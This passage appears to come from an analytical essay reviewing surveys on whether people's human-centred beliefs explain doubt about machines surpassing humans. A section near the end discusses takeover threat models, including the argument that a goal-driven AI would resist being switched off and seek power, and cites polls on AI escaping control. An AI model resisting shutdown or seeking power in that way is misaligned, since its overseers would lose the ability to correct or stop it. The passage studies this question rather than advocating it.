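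The relevant beliefs also do not all affect views of machines in the same direction. Riekki, Lindeman and Lipsanen (2013), in *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs*, surveyed 850 people and found that dualism, religiosity and belief in the paranormal were strongly correlated. *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (2024) reports an experiment in which 238 people received made-up predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. Those with more paranormal beliefs had more faith in the AI. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* reports another experiment, in which people who had just listed reasons against believing in God attributed less of a mind to a robot than people who had listed reasons in favour. A survey that measured only religiosity might find no effect on forecasts because dualism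 lowered them while belief in the paranormal raised them.

### Doubts about other minds in the universe

Belief in intelligent aliens is a useful comparison because aliens would also rival human intelligence, but nobody is trying to sell them. In *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) asked 6,114 people whether intelligent aliens exist and how special humans are compared with other potential intelligent life. Those who thought humans more special were less likely to believe in intelligent aliens (standardised coefficient −0.162), after allowing for curiosity, scepticism, anxiety, trust in institutions and exposure to content about UFOs. This is the best evidence that human-centredness goes with disbelief in other minds.

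The effect is small. People who scored one standard deviation higher on human-centredness scored about a tenth of a point lower on belief, on a five-point scale. If human-centredness were unrelated to the other traits, it would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in belief ($0.162^2 \approx 0.026$). Scepticism had a separate coefficient of −0.089, so human-centredness was not just a general reluctance to believe things.

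The sample was also very unusual. Participants responded to a link on social media, 95 per cent of them believed in intelligent aliens, and only 62 of the 6,114 disbelieved. With so few disbelievers, the study is better evidence about what separates "probably" from "definitely" than about why people disbelieve. Disbelief could also cause human-centredness, since a person who thinks that humans are alone in the universe has a strong reason to consider them special.

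According to Pew Research Center's *Religious Americans less likely to believe intelligent life exists on other planets*, highly religious Americans are much more sceptical about life elsewhere than less religious ones. This fits the idea that a human-centred picture of creation leaves little room for other minds. Surprisingly, though, religiosity did not predict forecasts in the survey of machine experience. Perhaps people think about aliens and machines differently, or the survey missed the effect.

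### How much disbelief there is to explain

Disbelief in machine successors was not obviously common in America in 2023, though people who make Turing's charge assume that it is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a representative survey of 1,099 adults that summer. Excluding those who said "never", the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Many were probably guessing at what the terms meant, since AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing. Still, most of these respondents clearly expected machines to rival human intelligence before long.

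How many people disbelieve also depends on how researchers ask. When Anthis and colleagues asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient, only 10 per cent answered that it never would. When they asked whether AI could ever be sentient and allowed "not sure" as an answer, about 24 per cent said that it could not. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes another study in which 44 per cent said that AI could never have feelings, and many participants gave the lack of a biological body as their reason. Dogs have biological bodies too, so this reason is not human exceptionalism.

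Doubts about machine feeling are much more common than doubts about machine intelligence. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 52 per cent of the public said that AI would never have emotions. Yet 59 per cent thought that the systems of 2024 were already more likely than not to be intelligent, meaning able to achieve goals in many environments, compared with 40 per cent of the AI researchers. It seems that a person can believe that only living things feel love and grief and still readily call a machine intelligent, much as Santoro and Monin's participants did.

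But doubts about whether machines can feel can lead to doubts about what they can do. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Someone who thinks this, and also thinks that machines will never feel anything, must conclude that no machine will be as good as a human at those tasks. A belief about what is special in humans can therefore lead to disbelief in machine successors, even without wounded pride. This reasoning assumes that the tasks require subjective experience, which most AI researchers rejected for every task on the list.

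Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The institute questioned the panel, called LEAP, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists judged how likely AI was to reach various levels of impact on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists could give AI a high rating without expecting machine successors, since a technology such as electricity can transform society without surpassing humans.

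The framing of a question can also make experts look more doubtful than they are. The discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgements. Suppose panelists must predict when experts will agree that a machine has matched humans. If experts raise their standards whenever a machine meets them, which is known as the AI effect, they will agree only some time after machines have the abilities. A panelist who expects this to continue could therefore give a late date while thinking very highly of future machines.

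Expecting machines to be capable is also different from expecting them to take control. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how likely 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the public thought it was that AI would escape control within ten years. On a scale where zero is neutral, the public averaged +18 per cent, leaning towards likely, and the experts averaged −24 per cent, leaning towards unlikely. The experts may be more doubtful because they have more intellectual pride to protect, as Turing might have said, because they know more about how the systems work, or because many of them earn a living from AI.

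### Whether people disbelieve what they dislike

Turing told a radio audience that many people oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they don't like it. A German survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), reported in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, allows a rough test of this. The researchers asked 1,100 people about what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or coming to see humans as a threat. Each person judged 15 of 71 such statements, rating how likely, risky and useful each development was and whether it was good or bad overall. If people disbelieved what they disliked, they should have rated the developments they thought bad as less likely. The researchers found no significant relation between how good people thought a development was and how likely they thought it was.

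This is evidence against a general habit of wishful disbelief, though not against every form of it. The researchers compared averages for the statements, so if proud people denied the unpleasant developments and frightened people exaggerated them, the two groups could cancel out. Also, few of the statements were about machines outdoing humans altogether, the idea that supposedly wounds people.

Other polls also show people expecting things they don't want. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that American adults thought AI would greatly change many human capacities over the following decade, mostly for the worse. However, *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that most people in an American sample disagreed with the gloomiest statements, including that AI will take over the world. But in the survey by Anthis and colleagues, 48 per cent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction,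 while 57 per cent thought humanity would be able to control powerful AI. Those figures add up to 105, so at least 5 per cent agreed with both, which suggests that some people agree with almost any survey statement.

### Other reasons for doubt

AI researchers have made bad predictions before. In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. The failure of that forecast is a good reason to discount the next one like it, and the reason has nothing to do with human dignity. The recent record is better, at least over short periods. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores and too low on revenue growth. But one good year doesn't outweigh decades of bad ones, and forecasting next year's benchmark scores is much easier than forecasting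 when machines will surpass us.

Some doubters, such as LeCun and Marcus, object to current methods. That objection can explain why someone expects machine successors to arrive late, but not why someone thinks they are impossible. LeCun wants to build machines that outperform humans at whatever humans do. If human exceptionalism were behind his doubts about language models, he would presumably doubt those machines too.

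People also have reason to distrust the companies that make the claims, because a firm seeking investors has a motive to say that its machines will soon change everything. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* found that only 23 per cent of American adults trusted AI companies in 2023. Some experts seem to reason this way too. LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. Those who gave high figures often cited a January 2025 claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one. Those who gave low figures mostly ignored such claims or dismissed them as corporate talk.

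But distrust can't be producing much disbelief among the public, because the Americans who distrusted the companies in 2023 also, on the whole, expected superintelligence soon. A person can think a company is dishonest and still expect it to succeed soon. In the study by Eldadi and colleagues, people who trusted institutions less were more likely to believe in aliens.

People might disbelieve in machine successors because science fiction makes the idea seem childish. Eldadi and colleagues found that how much science fiction people consumed did not help predict whether they believed in aliens. In their survey, 95 per cent of participants believed in aliens, but participants thought only 49 per cent of their friends, relatives and colleagues did. The researchers concluded that believers keep quiet for fear of looking unscientific. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were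 enthusiasts who had chosen to fill in a survey about aliens, unlike their friends. The researchers also cite a poll of 24 countries in which 47 per cent believed in alien civilisations, so the participants may have judged their friends quite accurately. Embarrassment could still lead people to hide a belief in machine successors, but surveys would then exaggerate how many people disbelieve.

The most ordinary explanation is that people expect the future to resemble the present. Turing gave this explanation in 1950, when he blamed disbelief on the narrow, ugly machines that people had seen. On this account, people should change their minds when the machines change, and they seem to have done so. Between late 2021 and the spring of 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release, Americans came to expect sentient AI significantly sooner, although the researchers had slightly changed the question.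 Americans probably didn't become much less human-centred in those eighteen months. The LEAP experts also raised their expectations within nine months. Researchers who use AI every day expect machine experience decades earlier than those who have stopped using it, though their expectations may be why they use it.

To separate general caution from human-centredness, researchers could also ask people about changes that involve no rival to humans, such as cheap fusion power or a human lifespan of 150 years. Someone who doubts these as well as superior machines is probably just cautious. Turing's explanation fits much better if a person expects fusion and long life but rules out superior machines.

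### Whether fear of a takeover is human-centred too

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who expect machines to take over are themselves being human-centred, because they imagine the machine as an ambitious man. Humans want to dominate one another because natural selection shaped them in competition with other humans, but a machine that engineers design to solve problems has no such history. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and it doesn't determine what those goals are, so in his view it is anthropomorphic to assume that a very clever machine would want to rule us.

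The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference. A machine whose only goal was to cure a disease would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't find the cure once it was off.

Butler's machines likewise came to rule without greed. But the reply works only if the machine plans far ahead and pursues its goal without much restraint. Pinker can answer that sensible engineers would not build such a machine, or would give it other goals that limit the first. The disagreement is then about engineering and how careful companies will be, and neither side can settle it by calling the other anthropocentric.

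Pinker is probably right about some of the people who are afraid. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Fewer AI researchers agreed (46 per cent) and more disagreed (25 per cent). The argument about the disease applies just as well to a machine that feels nothing. A machine that could suffer might have further reasons to resist us, so the majority of the public isn't necessarily wrong, but many of them may be picturing a resentful person.

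Pinker's argument is only about control. If he is right, machines might still surpass every human at intellectual work without ever trying to take over.

### Putting humans first and still expecting rivals

Caring about humanity's position does not necessarily make people unable to imagine losing it. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI and asked whether people should develop non-human minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them. Leading academics and executives signed it. Anyone who signed because of that question thought human replacement was plausible enough to act on, and wanted to prevent it.

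The letter shows that someone can hold normative anthropocentrism and still take machine successors seriously. It doesn't show that valuing humans makes people expect such successors, because people who thought the danger imaginary had little reason to sign. Signers also didn't all need to think that replacement was near. Marcus, for example, signed and had many other worries about AI, such as misinformation.

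It can even give them a reason to. Suppose that a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $V$, which will otherwise happen with probability $p$. The precaution is worth taking when

$$pV > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{V}.$$

For someone who values the human future at a hundred times the cost of the precaution, a chance of machine successors above 1 per cent justifies it. For someone who values that future ten times as much, a chance above 0.1 per cent is enough. The second person has reason to take a smaller chance seriously, even without thinking machine successors any likelier than the first person does.

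The public seems to combine the two attitudes as well. In the survey in which the median respondent expected superintelligence within five years, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69 per cent supported the six-month pause. Some supporters of the ban may have said that superintelligence would never happen, but the majority was so large that this can hardly be true of all of them.

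These people put humans first in the sense of wanting humans to stay in charge, and this does not appear to have kept them from taking the idea of machine successors seriously. If any kind of human-centredness causes disbelief, it is more likely to be the descriptive kind, the belief that human intelligence is something no machine could have. A survey could test this by also asking whether anything could ever think as well as a human and whether humans ought to remain in control. The first question would have to be about animals or aliens, because a question about machines would build in the answer. If the simple version of Turing's charge is right, people who answer yes to the second question should give lower forecasts. If the distinction between the two kinds matters, lower forecasts should come only from people who answer no to the first.
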